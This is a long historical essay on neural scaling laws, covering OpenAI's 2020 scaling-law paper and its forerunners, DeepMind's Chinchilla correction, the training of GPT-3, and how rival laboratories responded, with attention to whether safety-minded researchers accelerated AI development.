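The 2020 International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the field's main conferences, accepted the paper. It took 687 of 2,594 submissions that year, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2020 Venue Overview*. But OpenAI's 2020 paper soon overshadowed the study. *Machine Learning Scaling*, a long bibliography by the writer Gwern, includes the 2019 study in its general list but puts the OpenAI paper first in a separate group called "Key GPT papers".

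Rosenfeld went on studying scaling laws rather than moving to larger language models. In 2020 he and his collaborators found a scaling law for pruning, which removes the least important connections from a trained network so that it needs less computation to run. As more connections are removed, the error at first stays the same, then rises as a power law, and finally levels off at a high value. He next looked for the origin of scaling laws. He had one network label pictures and trained others to imitate it, some of them large enough to copy it exactly. Their errors followed the same kind of curve, so he concluded that the curve does not come mainly from networks being unable to represent the right answer.

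The thesis ends with a conjecture about how to improve on the power law. Engineers can reconstruct a sound exactly from a finite number of samples if the sound has no frequencies above a certain limit. Rosenfeld suggested that if the patterns in real data are limited in a similar way, some learning method might reach the lowest possible error with a finite dataset. He named such methods "Nyquist learners", after the engineer Harry Nyquist, but did not build one.

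All this follows from the purpose Rosenfeld gives in his thesis. He regarded the cost of training as the field's main problem because it concentrated research in rich organizations, slowed progress and harmed the environment. He wanted scaling laws so that researchers would no longer have to train one large network after another to get answers.

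## OpenAI's scaling-law paper of January 2020

Unlike Rosenfeld, OpenAI's team mostly wanted to know what it would gain from larger networks. Its paper followed about two years of related work, and Dario Amodei took part in all of it. In November 2017 he was OpenAI's team lead for safety research, according to TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017).

### The memo and the compute trend

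Amodei wrote a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he summarized much later for Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026). Its thesis was that clever new methods matter very little and that only seven things matter much. Four are the amount of computing power, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, and the length of training. The fifth is a training goal that never runs out, such as predicting the next word or winning a game. The last two are numerical precautions that keep training stable. He was writing about AI in general, since researchers at the time were scaling up systems for robotics and games as well as language models.

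He dates the memo to 2017 but also says that GPT-1 had just come out, which would mean the middle of 2018. In his summary he gives no reason for writing it, whether about safety or anything else. The summary is therefore evidence only of what he believed, and it is rather weak because he was recalling the memo eight or nine years later, after events had largely confirmed his view. In the same interview he says that when he "first saw the scaling back in 2019" he gave it only about even odds, so the memo seems to have been a hypothesis he still wanted to test.

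In May 2018 Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez published *AI and compute*, an OpenAI study of how much compute fifteen of the best-known AI systems had used in training. Where a paper described its network in enough detail, they counted the operations needed for one example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the days of training, usually assuming that the chips did useful work a third of the time. For AlexNet, an image recognizer from 2012, the two methods differed by only about 7 percent. They found that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Later researchers, with more systems and data up to 2022, put the doubling time closer to six months.

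Amodei and Hernandez gave their reasons in the post. They wrote that it was "critical to start addressing both safety and malicious use of AI today" because rapid gains in capability were possible, and they called foresight "essential to responsible policymaking". They also explained that the growth could continue because the largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. An investor, unlike a policymaker, could take those figures as a reason to spend more on AI.

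### How large a batch is useful

Laboratories train big networks quickly by dividing each batch of examples among many chips. This works only while larger batches still help. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, December 2018) showed how to predict the batch size at which they stop helping.

Every example suggests a slightly different change to the network's parameters, and the training program applies the average. If the suggestions nearly agree, a few examples are enough. If they conflict, the program has to average many of them to find a good direction. The team measured the conflict with a ratio called the gradient noise scale:

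noise scale = (total variance of the suggested changes) ÷ (squared length of the average change)

A batch much smaller than the noise scale leaves something to gain, and doubling it nearly halves the number of steps. A batch much larger than the noise scale wastes computation. McCandlish and colleagues found that the trade-off fits a simple curve:

(steps ÷ fewest possible steps − 1) × (examples ÷ fewest possible examples − 1) = 1

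If a laboratory trains on twice the minimum number of examples, it also needs twice the minimum number of steps. With three times the minimum number of examples, it needs only 1.5 times the minimum number of steps. The best batch size varied about a millionfold between tasks, from small image datasets to the video game Dota, and the noise scale usually predicted it to within a factor of ten. The noise scale was larger for harder tasks and rose as a network improved.

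In the paper, the three researchers gave technical reasons for the work, including a wish to understand how learning scales with computation and data. They named Baidu's 2017 study as an earlier attempt at that question and thanked its lead author, Joel Hestness, for comments on a draft. OpenAI therefore drew on the Baidu study and Hestness's comments as well as on what Amodei remembered.

They wrote about safety in a post for a wider audience, OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018). They said the growth of compute "emphasizes the urgency of research into making sure such systems are safe", and they saw using such measurements to predict future systems as a central task for AI policy. But at the top of the same post, they presented their finding as "removing one potential limit to further growth of AI systems". They evidently knew that the work could help people build more powerful AI as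 well as foresee it.

### Who was worried, and who was not

Kaplan and colleagues do not mention safety in the paper. They come closest to a warning in the discussion, where they remark that smooth improvement in the loss may hide sudden changes in what a model can do. Their practical advice is about building larger models, and they suggest that "big models may be more important than big data". Any evidence of a safety motive has to come from what they did and wrote elsewhere.

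The evidence is strongest for Amodei. According to an undated biography in Microsoft's *Fireside Chat with Dario Amodei*, he ran OpenAI's safety research and advised Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. Before the 2020 paper, he had twice published a safety reason for studying scale, the second time in a company post he wrote with Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, who led the research. The post dates from the right period, but the reason appears in a closing paragraph with three authors, which is weak evidence about any one of them.

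Tom Brown helped write the fast Transformer code for the 2020 paper. He had also worked with Amodei and the safety researcher Paul Christiano on a 2017 method for training AI from human preferences. Brown, Jeffrey Wu and Alec Radford co-wrote a follow-up, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Working on such a paper makes a safety motive more likely but does not establish one, since Radford's main work was building the GPT models. There is no comparable evidence for the other four authors, Tom Henighan, Benjamin Chess, Rewon Child and Scott Gray, who worked on the comparison with older networks, the text collections and the code.

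Kaplan and colleagues thank eleven people for discussions and comments on drafts. Four of them were professionally concerned with the consequences of AI. Christiano had also supplied "initial ideas" for the noise-scale work. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy was preparing a forecast of when AI might transform the economy. Chris Olah studied what happens inside neural networks, largely so that people could check them for danger. Jack Clark ran OpenAI's policy work and had helped edit the December 2018 post. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, is also thanked, but he was then known chiefly as a believer in scale, and his prominent work on safety came later. Several others were academics, such as the linguist Jason Eisner and the astrophysicist Brice Ménard, both colleagues of Kaplan's at Johns Hopkins.

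So people who worried about AI for a living had the chance to object before publication. Whether any of them did is unknown.

Amodei has since given fuller reasons. In 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that his group had measured the trends on models costing $1,000 or $10,000 and forecast that they would hold for models costing billions. This persuaded the group that the technology would matter for the economy and national security, and that somebody had to build it carefully. In 2023 he told Midha that the best solutions to safety problems nearly always involve AI itself, so safety researchers need powerful models. The first reason agrees with what he wrote in 2018. The second does not appear in either post from that year and should not be read back into the 2020 paper. Judging by the record from the time, Amodei meets the definition of a safety-motivated researcher, McCandlish,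 Kaplan and Brown may meet it, and the paper was the joint work of people with different interests.

### The experiments and the three laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and at least a few other users had liked. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the samples of text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. To find the effect of size, the team trained models of many sizes on the whole collection until they had almost stopped improving. To find the effect of data, they trained one large model on smaller and smaller samples, and stopped each run when the loss on unseen text no longer fell. To find the effect of compute, they compared all the training runs and picked the model with the lowest loss for each amount of compute. They then used the noise-scale formula to correct for most runs having used the same batch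 size.

Each of the three experiments gave a power law. In the table, *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens, and *C* is the training compute in petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). The last three columns follow by arithmetic.

| What limits the model | Loss | Cut in loss from doubling it | Cut from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
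| Parameters | (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076 | 5.1% | 16% | 9,100 times |
| Data | (5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*)^0.095 | 6.4% | 20% | 1,500 times |
| Compute, well divided | (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.050 | 3.4% | 11% | a million times |

For a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the first law gives a loss of 2.30, so the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 10 percent. With ten times the parameters, the loss is 1.93 and the probability about 14 percent. Under the third law, the loss is 2.66 with one petaflop-day of compute, 2.37 with ten and 2.11 with a hundred. Compute has the smallest exponent because a laboratory must divide it between a larger model and more training, and each of these grows by a smaller factor than the total compute.

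The team also found that a model's shape mattered little. A model with six very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a model with 48 narrower ones. On books and Wikipedia, which differ from the training text, the loss was somewhat higher but fell in parallel as models grew. The type of network mattered more. LSTMs, an older type that Baidu had used, predicted the first words of a passage as well as Transformers did but fell behind on later words. This supports Amodei's remark that an LSTM would have had a different slope.

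### How to divide a compute budget

For the allocation rule, Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss to model size and the number of training steps *S*:

loss = (6.5 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.077 + (2,100 / *S*)^0.76

The first term is the loss a model of this size would reach if it trained forever. The second is the extra loss from stopping early. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model lowers the first term but leaves fewer training steps, which raises the second.

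The best compromise is the point where a slightly larger model would lower the first term by as much as it raises the second. When *N* grows by 1 percent, the first term falls by 0.077 percent. The number of steps must shrink by about 1 percent, so the second term rises by 0.76 percent. The two changes cancel when the second term is about a tenth of the first. A laboratory should therefore stop training when the loss is still about 10 percent above the level it would eventually reach.

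Laboratories normally trained a model until it had nearly finished improving. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a laboratory could reach the same loss with 65 percent less compute if it instead used a model 2.7 times larger and stopped much sooner.

They then found empirically that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of text as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, a laboratory should make its model 10^0.73, or 5.4, times larger and use 10^0.27, or 1.9, times as much text. Nearly all the extra text should go into larger batches, and the number of steps should hardly change. The noise-scale work was useful here because larger batches can run on more chips at once, so a laboratory could use far more compute without taking many more steps.

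Kaplan and colleagues saw that the rule could not hold indefinitely. It increases the amount of training text so slowly that a large enough model would have to do better than their own data law allows. They estimated that this conflict would arise at roughly 10,000 petaflop-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that this point might mark the best performance a Transformer language model could achieve. They also noted that Baidu's study had found the opposite relation, with data growing faster than model size, but did not try to explain the disagreement.

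### DeepMind's correction

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, ran a similar study, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. With ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times larger.

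DeepMind tested this by training a large model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.5 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 60 percent for Gopher. By September 2023 Amodei himself gave the corrected rule, telling Midha that model size and the amount of data should each grow with the square root of compute.

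The table compares the rules for a tenfold increase in compute. The first and third rows follow from published exponents, but neither team proposed them as rules for allocating compute.

| Source | Growth of model | Growth of text |
|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, 2017 | 2.6 times | 3.9 times |
| Komatsuzaki, 2019 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019 (WikiText-103) | 3.7 times | 2.7 times |
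| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |

OpenAI's rule came from the largest experiments before 2022, yet it was the furthest from DeepMind's. Komatsuzaki's growth rates matched DeepMind's, but he had assumed them, and he recommended 5 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla used 20. Baidu's curves were also closer to DeepMind's rule than OpenAI's rule was, partly by luck, since Baidu's team had been studying a different question.

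Researchers have disagreed about what went wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, the size of the correction that the training program makes at each step. In the 2020 experiments, it fell gradually to zero over 250,000 steps. A model measured partway through a run had not settled, so its loss was higher than if its training had been planned to end there. Kaplan and colleagues had judged the learning-rate schedule mostly irrelevant as long as the rate ended near zero, but their mid-run measurements did not meet that condition.

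This explanation was plausible but seems to have been mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's result, then removed possible causes of its disagreement with DeepMind's one at a time. They arrived at DeepMind's rule without changing how the learning rate fell. The difference came from OpenAI's leaving out the computation in the network's last layer, using settings that did not suit small models, and giving those models too long a warm-up, the period when the learning rate rises from zero. The warm-up took 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, whereas at 20 tokens per parameter, a model of 10 million parameters should train on only 200 million tokens in total.

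Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, also attribute most of the difference between the two laws to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding, a table with a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, because the trend looked cleaner without it. The omission hardly matters in a large model, but one of their small, two-layer models had about 390,000 parameters by their count and another 6.4 million in the table.

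A simple calculation shows how this could mislead them. Suppose DeepMind's rule is right, and a laboratory doubles both the width and the number of layers of a very small model. The table doubles in size, and since it makes up nearly the whole model, the training text should double too. The parameters outside the table grow eightfold. If one counts only those parameters, training compute grows 8 × 2, or 16 times. Eight is 16 to the power 0.75, so anyone counting this way would conclude that model size should grow as compute to the power 0.75. That is very close to OpenAI's 0.73, although the true exponent under DeepMind's rule is 0.5.

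### What the mistake cost

Near the scale of the experiments, the mistake wasted little compute. By Kaplan and colleagues' own formula, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size wastes no more than 20 percent. But the error grows with scale. Each tenfold increase in compute makes the recommended model another 1.7 times too large, so a thousandfold increase makes it about five times too large.

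With 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, for example, the 2020 rule gives about 200 billion parameters and 130 billion tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio, the same compute would train a model with 36 billion parameters on 720 billion tokens.

According to DeepMind's fitted equation, a model with 35 billion parameters trained on 700 billion tokens would have matched the loss of the larger Gopher with less than a third of the compute. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) found mistakes in that fit, and by its corrected equation the saving is closer to half. Oversized models also cost more to use, because the computation for each word grows with the number of parameters.

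The 2020 paper's effect on the size of budgets matters more for the speed-up than its mistake about how to divide them, because a laboratory that wastes half of a budget ten times larger than before still ends up with a much better model. Laboratories that followed the paper did get weaker models for their money, but this slowed AI down only if they would otherwise have found something better. The paper's advice to use fresh text and stop early was already better than the repeated passes that Komatsuzaki had criticized.

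### What was new

Much of the 2020 paper had precedents in work from 2017 and 2019. Kaplan and colleagues added measurements on much larger models, showed that a Transformer's shape hardly mattered, and measured the relation between compute and loss directly. The paper's rule for allocating compute was its most original part but held up worst.

The compute law held up better, though its exact form changed. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (October 2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for images, video and mathematics, but these included a constant minimum loss, as Rosenfeld's equation had.

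A law for compute lets someone estimate how good a model will be from the size of the budget alone. Amodei had called for this kind of foresight in 2018, and forecasters who worried about AI could use the law without access to a laboratory. An executive deciding whether to pay for a model a hundred times larger needed the same estimate. For this equation, at least, the same publication helped forecasters and encouraged investors.

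## GPT-3 and how rival laboratories responded

OpenAI's leaders knew the compute law months before anyone outside the company could read it. Anthropic says several of its future founders worked out the scaling laws in 2019 and then led the training of GPT-3, "justified in part by these results". Rival laboratories could first read the equations on January 23, 2020, and the GPT-3 paper on May 28. OpenAI began letting some outsiders try the model in June.

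### Ten thousand chips

The journalist Karen Hao gives a detailed account of the decision in *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI. The Intercept (2026), which interviewed her, presents the book as an exposé of the AI industry's harm to people and the environment and of its colonial ambitions. Hao is clearly arguing a case, but she began interviewing Amodei in 2019, before GPT-3 made him famous.

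In her account, Amodei came to language models through a safety project. One of his teams had taught a simulated figure to do backflips by asking people which of its attempts they preferred. He wanted to try the method on a system that could hold a real conversation about human values, and GPT-1 was too weak for that. So he worked with Alec Radford, and his researchers trained larger and larger models, up to GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. Another of his teams was working out the scaling laws at the same time. Amodei began to see language models as perhaps the fastest path to general intelligence, while OpenAI's main alternative, a robotic hand, kept breaking down.

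OpenAI had warned that people might misuse GPT-2, and a bigger model would be more dangerous. Amodei therefore argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but delay the release, to gain a lead over less careful competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed. Amodei's critics still hold this argument against him. Kantrowitz reports that some colleagues found Amodei too concerned with keeping the technology's potential secret, which is consistent with delaying the release.

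Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 V100s, then the most powerful chips Nvidia sold for training. Amodei wanted to use all of them on a single model. At the time, researchers considered a training run large if it used a few dozen chips, and a doctoral student at MIT or Stanford was lucky to have ten. According to Hao, many people at OpenAI doubted the plan would work. Others thought smaller steps would be more scientific and predictable. But three leaders supported Amodei: Ilya Sutskever, who wanted to test his belief in scale; Greg Brockman, a co-founder who wanted to raise the company's profile; and Altman, who wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible. Amodei ended up with more than half of the company's computing power.

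He may not have used every chip for the final run, since the GPT-3 paper mentions only "part of" a Microsoft cluster. At 30 trillion useful operations a second per chip, a plausible rate for a V100, 10,000 chips could have trained GPT-3 in about 12 days.

The scaling law was a good answer to the colleagues who wanted smaller steps for predictability, because it predicted the loss of a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2. But it did not predict what such a model would be able to do, which other people were asking. The three men who backed Amodei did not need an equation to persuade them, since Sutskever had believed in scale for years and the other two had business reasons. The law probably made the proposal easier to defend, but the proposal might well have gone through without it.

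### How the law shaped the model

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. Its 31 authors include all ten from the scaling-law paper, who used their earlier results in several ways.

The GPT-3 team trained "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical", and they cite the 2020 scaling-law paper as the reason. They note that the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 took about the same compute as RoBERTa-Large, roughly 50 petaflop-days, although it was nearly eight times larger than that 355-million-parameter model, which Facebook built in 2019. The team also relied on the finding that a Transformer's shape hardly matters, and chose the number and width of the layers to suit the hardware. They measured the gradient noise scale during training to set the batch size,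 which was 3.2 million tokens for the largest model.

OpenAI followed the scaling law only loosely. It trained all eight models, even the smallest, on 300 billion tokens. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an analysis of the results, notes that this was more text than was efficient by the standards of the 2020 paper. GPT-3 used about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. For that much compute, the 2020 rule gives a model of roughly 320 billion parameters and only 160 billion tokens, while the ratio that DeepMind later used for Chinchilla gives about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. OpenAI was right to use a smaller model and more text than its own rule called for, but it should have gone much further.

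The loss itself came out almost exactly as expected. Brown and colleagues plotted training curves for the eight models and for six tiny ones, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. The power law continued for two more powers of ten in compute than the 2020 paper had covered, with "only a slight (if any) departure". Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) gives the formula for the trend, with compute in petaflop-days. For GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop-days, the loss is

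2.57 × 3,640^(−0.048) ≈ 1.73

The compute law in the 2020 paper gives 1.76. The two figures come from different collections of text, so they match a little less closely than they appear to, but this was still about as good a forecast as a laboratory could want before spending millions of dollars.

GPT-3's loss was about a quarter lower than GPT-2's. Gwern says that it was half of GPT-2's, but he compares figures in different units. His figure for GPT-2, 3.3, is in bits, and his figure for GPT-3, 1.73, is in nats, which use natural logarithms. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 in nats. The typical probability that the model gave to the right token therefore rose from about 10 percent to about 18 percent.

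This modest improvement came with an ability that the equations had not predicted. Given a few examples of a task in its prompt, GPT-3 could often complete a new case without further training, a skill called few-shot learning. Brown and colleagues had thought it "plausible" that this skill would improve with scale. In one of their tests, LAMBADA, the model must supply the last word of a passage, which can be predicted only by reading the whole passage. GPT-3 scored 76 percent without examples and 86 percent with them, compared with a previous record of 68 percent. Examples lowered the score of the smallest of the eight models by almost 20 points.

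Some of the gain on LAMBADA came from the new way of prompting. With examples in the prompt, even the 2.7-billion-parameter version beat the previous record, set by a model six times its size. GPT-3 still did badly on some tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. A bug had left some test questions in the training text. The team could not afford to train the model again, but estimated that the effect on most scores was small.

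### What rivals had built before GPT-3

Several companies were already building large language models when the 2020 paper came out. Of the four models below, three were finished or nearly finished by then, and the fourth followed within weeks, too soon for the paper to have prompted it.

| Model | Company | Date | Parameters | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | September 2019 | 8.3 billion | showing how to split a model across many chips |
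| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | comparing ways to adapt one model to many tasks |
| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | conversation |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | answering questions, summarizing, and showing off training software |

Even without the scaling law, the largest language models grew from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to 17 billion in a year. But each company had a more immediate goal than finding out how far scaling could improve models. Nvidia sells chips, and it gave away the Megatron code that Meta and others later used to train models of GPT-3's size. Google's T5 team concluded that size mattered a great deal but did not propose a model a hundred times larger.

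Meena is the most revealing case, although it has the fewest parameters. The research group Epoch AI estimates that its training took 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about a third as much as GPT-3's. Google's researchers used that compute to train a fairly small model on the same conversations many times. Under the 2020 rule, they would have used it to train a model of about 150 billion parameters. DeepMind's researchers later wrote that GPT-3 took ten times more compute than earlier work. That may be true compared with Turing-NLG, but not compared with Meena if Epoch's estimate is right.

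In January 2020, Google had the hardware to train something close to GPT-3 but used it to build a chatbot. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that studied how such models spread, concluded that Google and DeepMind had enough computing power, data and engineering skill, but had not built such a model because they did not know how useful it would be or how predictably language models improve with scale.

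Many people read the early results as a warning against scaling further. Turing-NLG had twice as many parameters as Megatron-LM but scored only 1.5 points higher on LAMBADA. One group of researchers cited this as evidence that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward", a remark that Brown and colleagues quote to disagree with it. Even Gwern, a sympathetic reader of the scaling-law papers, thought that Meena, T5 and Turing-NLG showed the scaling curves starting to bend. He expected models with more than 100 billion parameters to be hard to justify.

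### Gwern's verdict on Google Brain and DeepMind

GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind about scale, but he still doubted OpenAI's competitors. He wrote that Google's two large AI laboratories at the time, DeepMind and the California-based Google Brain, had the money, hardware and people to respond. "But I think they lack a vision," he added, explaining that they did not believe in scale the way Sutskever and Amodei did.

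Gwern thought Google Brain was too practical. It had just built GShard, a translation model with far more parameters than GPT-3, but he supposed that Google had built it mainly because it might be useful in Google Translate. GShard was also a mixture of experts, a network that uses only a small part of its parameters for each token and so needs much less compute than a dense model of the same size, which uses all of them. In his view, DeepMind expected to reach general intelligence by inventing the equivalent of a brain one module at a time. It would scale up a module that worked, as it had with its Go-playing programs, but it would not bet the company on one simple design. Three months after GPT-3, he challenged readers to name another dense model even as large as Turing-NLG.

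OpenAI had neither DeepMind's funding nor its headcount. Gwern compared it to a start-up that has staked everything on a secret, and he doubted that GPT-3 would set off an arms race. He was unsure about Chinese companies. They seemed interested in general intelligence, but he suspected that easy money was drawing their researchers to surveillance and online shopping instead.

All this was an outsider's reading of what the laboratories published and what their researchers wrote on Twitter. From the outside, it appeared correct about the summer of 2020. But it did not include the work at DeepMind, where researchers were already scaling up language models and would have one larger than GPT-3 by the end of the year.

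### Geoffrey Irving's memo

Geoffrey Irving was a safety research lead at OpenAI before he moved to DeepMind in October 2019. Hao reports that soon after arriving, Irving circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI. It argued for the benefits of scaling up language models and for the "pure language" hypothesis, roughly that a system could become generally intelligent by learning from text alone.

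Irving's reasons had to do with safety. Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, introduces him as the head of DeepMind's scalable alignment team, which looked for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. At OpenAI he had proposed one such method, debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. The hope is that the judge can tell which system is right even on questions the judge couldn't answer alone. Researchers need a strong language model to test debate properly, because the systems have to argue well in ordinary language.

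The result was Gopher, which DeepMind later surpassed with Chinchilla. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) call the development of safe AI "a central motivation of our work" and name debate as one of the methods that require highly capable models. Irving is listed last among the authors, a position often held by a senior adviser. The contributions list credits him with helping to design the model and its training, working on the number format that let it fit on the chips, and writing parts of the paper.

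Irving himself gives the memo less weight than this suggests. He told Rethink Priorities that colleagues at DeepMind began scaling up language models for alignment soon after he joined, and that GPT-3 then "did add an organizational push". Hao writes that GPT-3 convinced the laboratory to put more resources into the work. The two accounts broadly agree that a small project existed before GPT-3 and became a large one afterwards.

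Irving fits the definition of a safety-motivated researcher better than anyone on the 2020 paper, except possibly Amodei. Yet he took the argument for larger models to DeepMind, OpenAI's strongest competitor, three months before the paper appeared. If OpenAI had kept the equations to itself, DeepMind would still have had a former OpenAI researcher making that argument. His move also makes DeepMind a poor guide to what would have happened without the safety researchers. Its early start on Gopher shows that it was moving toward GPT-3's scale on its own schedule, but one of the people behind that start had come from OpenAI.

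### After GPT-3

The first rival to announce a dense model in GPT-3's class was the South Korean company Naver, in May 2021. Others soon followed.

| Model | Laboratory | Made public | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | May 2021 | 137 billion |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion (mixture of experts) |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs, Israel | August 2021 | 178 billion |
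| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion |

DeepMind kept Gopher secret for about a year after training it, so the announcement date can mislead readers about when the work was done. *Language modelling at scale*, DeepMind's announcement of the model, described work on language models as part of "a broader portfolio of AI research". In the same period, the company was also working on Gato, a single network that could chat, play video games and control a robot arm.

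According to Hao, Google researchers were shocked that OpenAI had beaten them with the Transformer, their own invention. Jeff Dean, who ran the company's research division, urged his staff to pool the compute from their separate language and image projects and train one giant model. Google's leaders did not adopt the idea. The company continued with several efforts at once, including LaMDA, a successor to Meena that it kept from the public.

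Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, asked their managers for similar resources and did not get them, so they scraped together computing power on their own initiative. Hao attributes some of the resistance to Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, who disliked what he saw as OpenAI's crude reliance on scale. Meta's OPT-175B, which came two years after GPT-3, was an open attempt to copy it. The team trained the model within only 78 days of starting the project, although it could read the GPT-3 paper and build on Nvidia's code.

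Hao writes that the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu took an interest in large models after GPT-3 but treated them as one more line of research and did not suspend other projects to fund them. Huawei helped build PanGu-α, a 200-billion-parameter model that was badly undertrained, perhaps because its builders ran short of time or money.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022, changed this within months. Google's management declared a "code red", and Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, merged Google Brain with DeepMind. Gwern writes in a later note to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that Pichai ordered the combined laboratory to build a competitor, Gemini, and that this ended the research on Gato. Mark Zuckerberg turned Meta's resources to generative AI. Chinese companies and investors began eagerly funding very large models once they saw how they might get their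 money back.

### Did nobody commit before ChatGPT?

Hao concludes from this history that no other company or investor, even in Silicon Valley, put "unqualified sums into scaling" until after ChatGPT. She calls this conclusion startling, and thinks such spending required OpenAI's billionaire backers, its ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have got a billion dollars for a technology without explaining what it would look like and what it would be good for.

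The claim is false if "unqualified sums" means enough money to match GPT-3. By the usual rule of thumb, LaMDA took slightly more compute than GPT-3, Gopher took 1.6 times as much, and PaLM, which Google trained on 780 billion tokens, took eight times as much. Google published PaLM seven months before ChatGPT came out. Looking back in May 2022, Gwern wrote that Google Brain and DeepMind were now "prioritizing scaling", and he expected companies to treat $10 million training runs as an ordinary operating expense.

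Wu Dao 2.0 is the weakest counterexample, even though it had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3. It was a mixture of experts, so its parameter count is a poor guide to the compute used to train it. Gwern found samples from Wu Dao and PanGu underwhelming, and later concluded that much of the Chinese work on such models in those years had been worthless. Wu Dao 2.0 does show that a Chinese institution wanted to be seen to have surpassed OpenAI within about a year of GPT-3, but not that anyone in China had made OpenAI's bet on scaling.

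Hao's conclusion holds up better if it refers to what companies were willing to give up. Before ChatGPT, no large company dropped its other research or reorganized its laboratories for language models. Meta did risk its reputation in August 2022 by letting the American public talk to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot built on OPT-175B, and many people mocked its replies. Three months earlier, Gwern had predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. He has since called this his most important wrong prediction, and blames a shock that nobody could have foreseen, even inside OpenAI, where staff regarded ChatGPT as a modest improvement with a more convenient web page.

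Her argument is less convincing as a reply to people who think large language models were inevitable. PaLM shows that Google would pay for a far larger model than GPT-3 without any threat from ChatGPT. But neither PaLM nor any other model in the second table shows what Google would have done without GPT-3, because they all appeared after the field knew what OpenAI had achieved. The only evidence about that comes from the models released before May 2020 and DeepMind's early work. It shows that laboratories had plenty of hardware and were growing their models quickly, but hardly anyone outside OpenAI was prepared to scale up by two orders of magnitude at once.

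### The equation and the demonstration

GPT-3 mattered much more to rival laboratories than the 2020 paper did. A well-equipped laboratory persuaded by the paper in January 2020 could have started a large training run at once and, at the pace of Meta's 78 days, had its own GPT-3 by the middle of April. Even at half that pace, it could have finished by the end of June. No rival announced such a model that year. DeepMind came closest, and Irving credits the extra push there to GPT-3, not to the equations.

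Rae and colleagues cite Kaplan and colleagues for the power law, but write that GPT-3 "realised in practice" the gains the law had predicted. Rethink Priorities found that Google and DeepMind had lacked two pieces of knowledge, which roughly match this distinction between prediction and demonstration. Readers could learn from the 2020 paper that improvement was predictable, but they had to see GPT-3 at work to learn that the improvement was useful.

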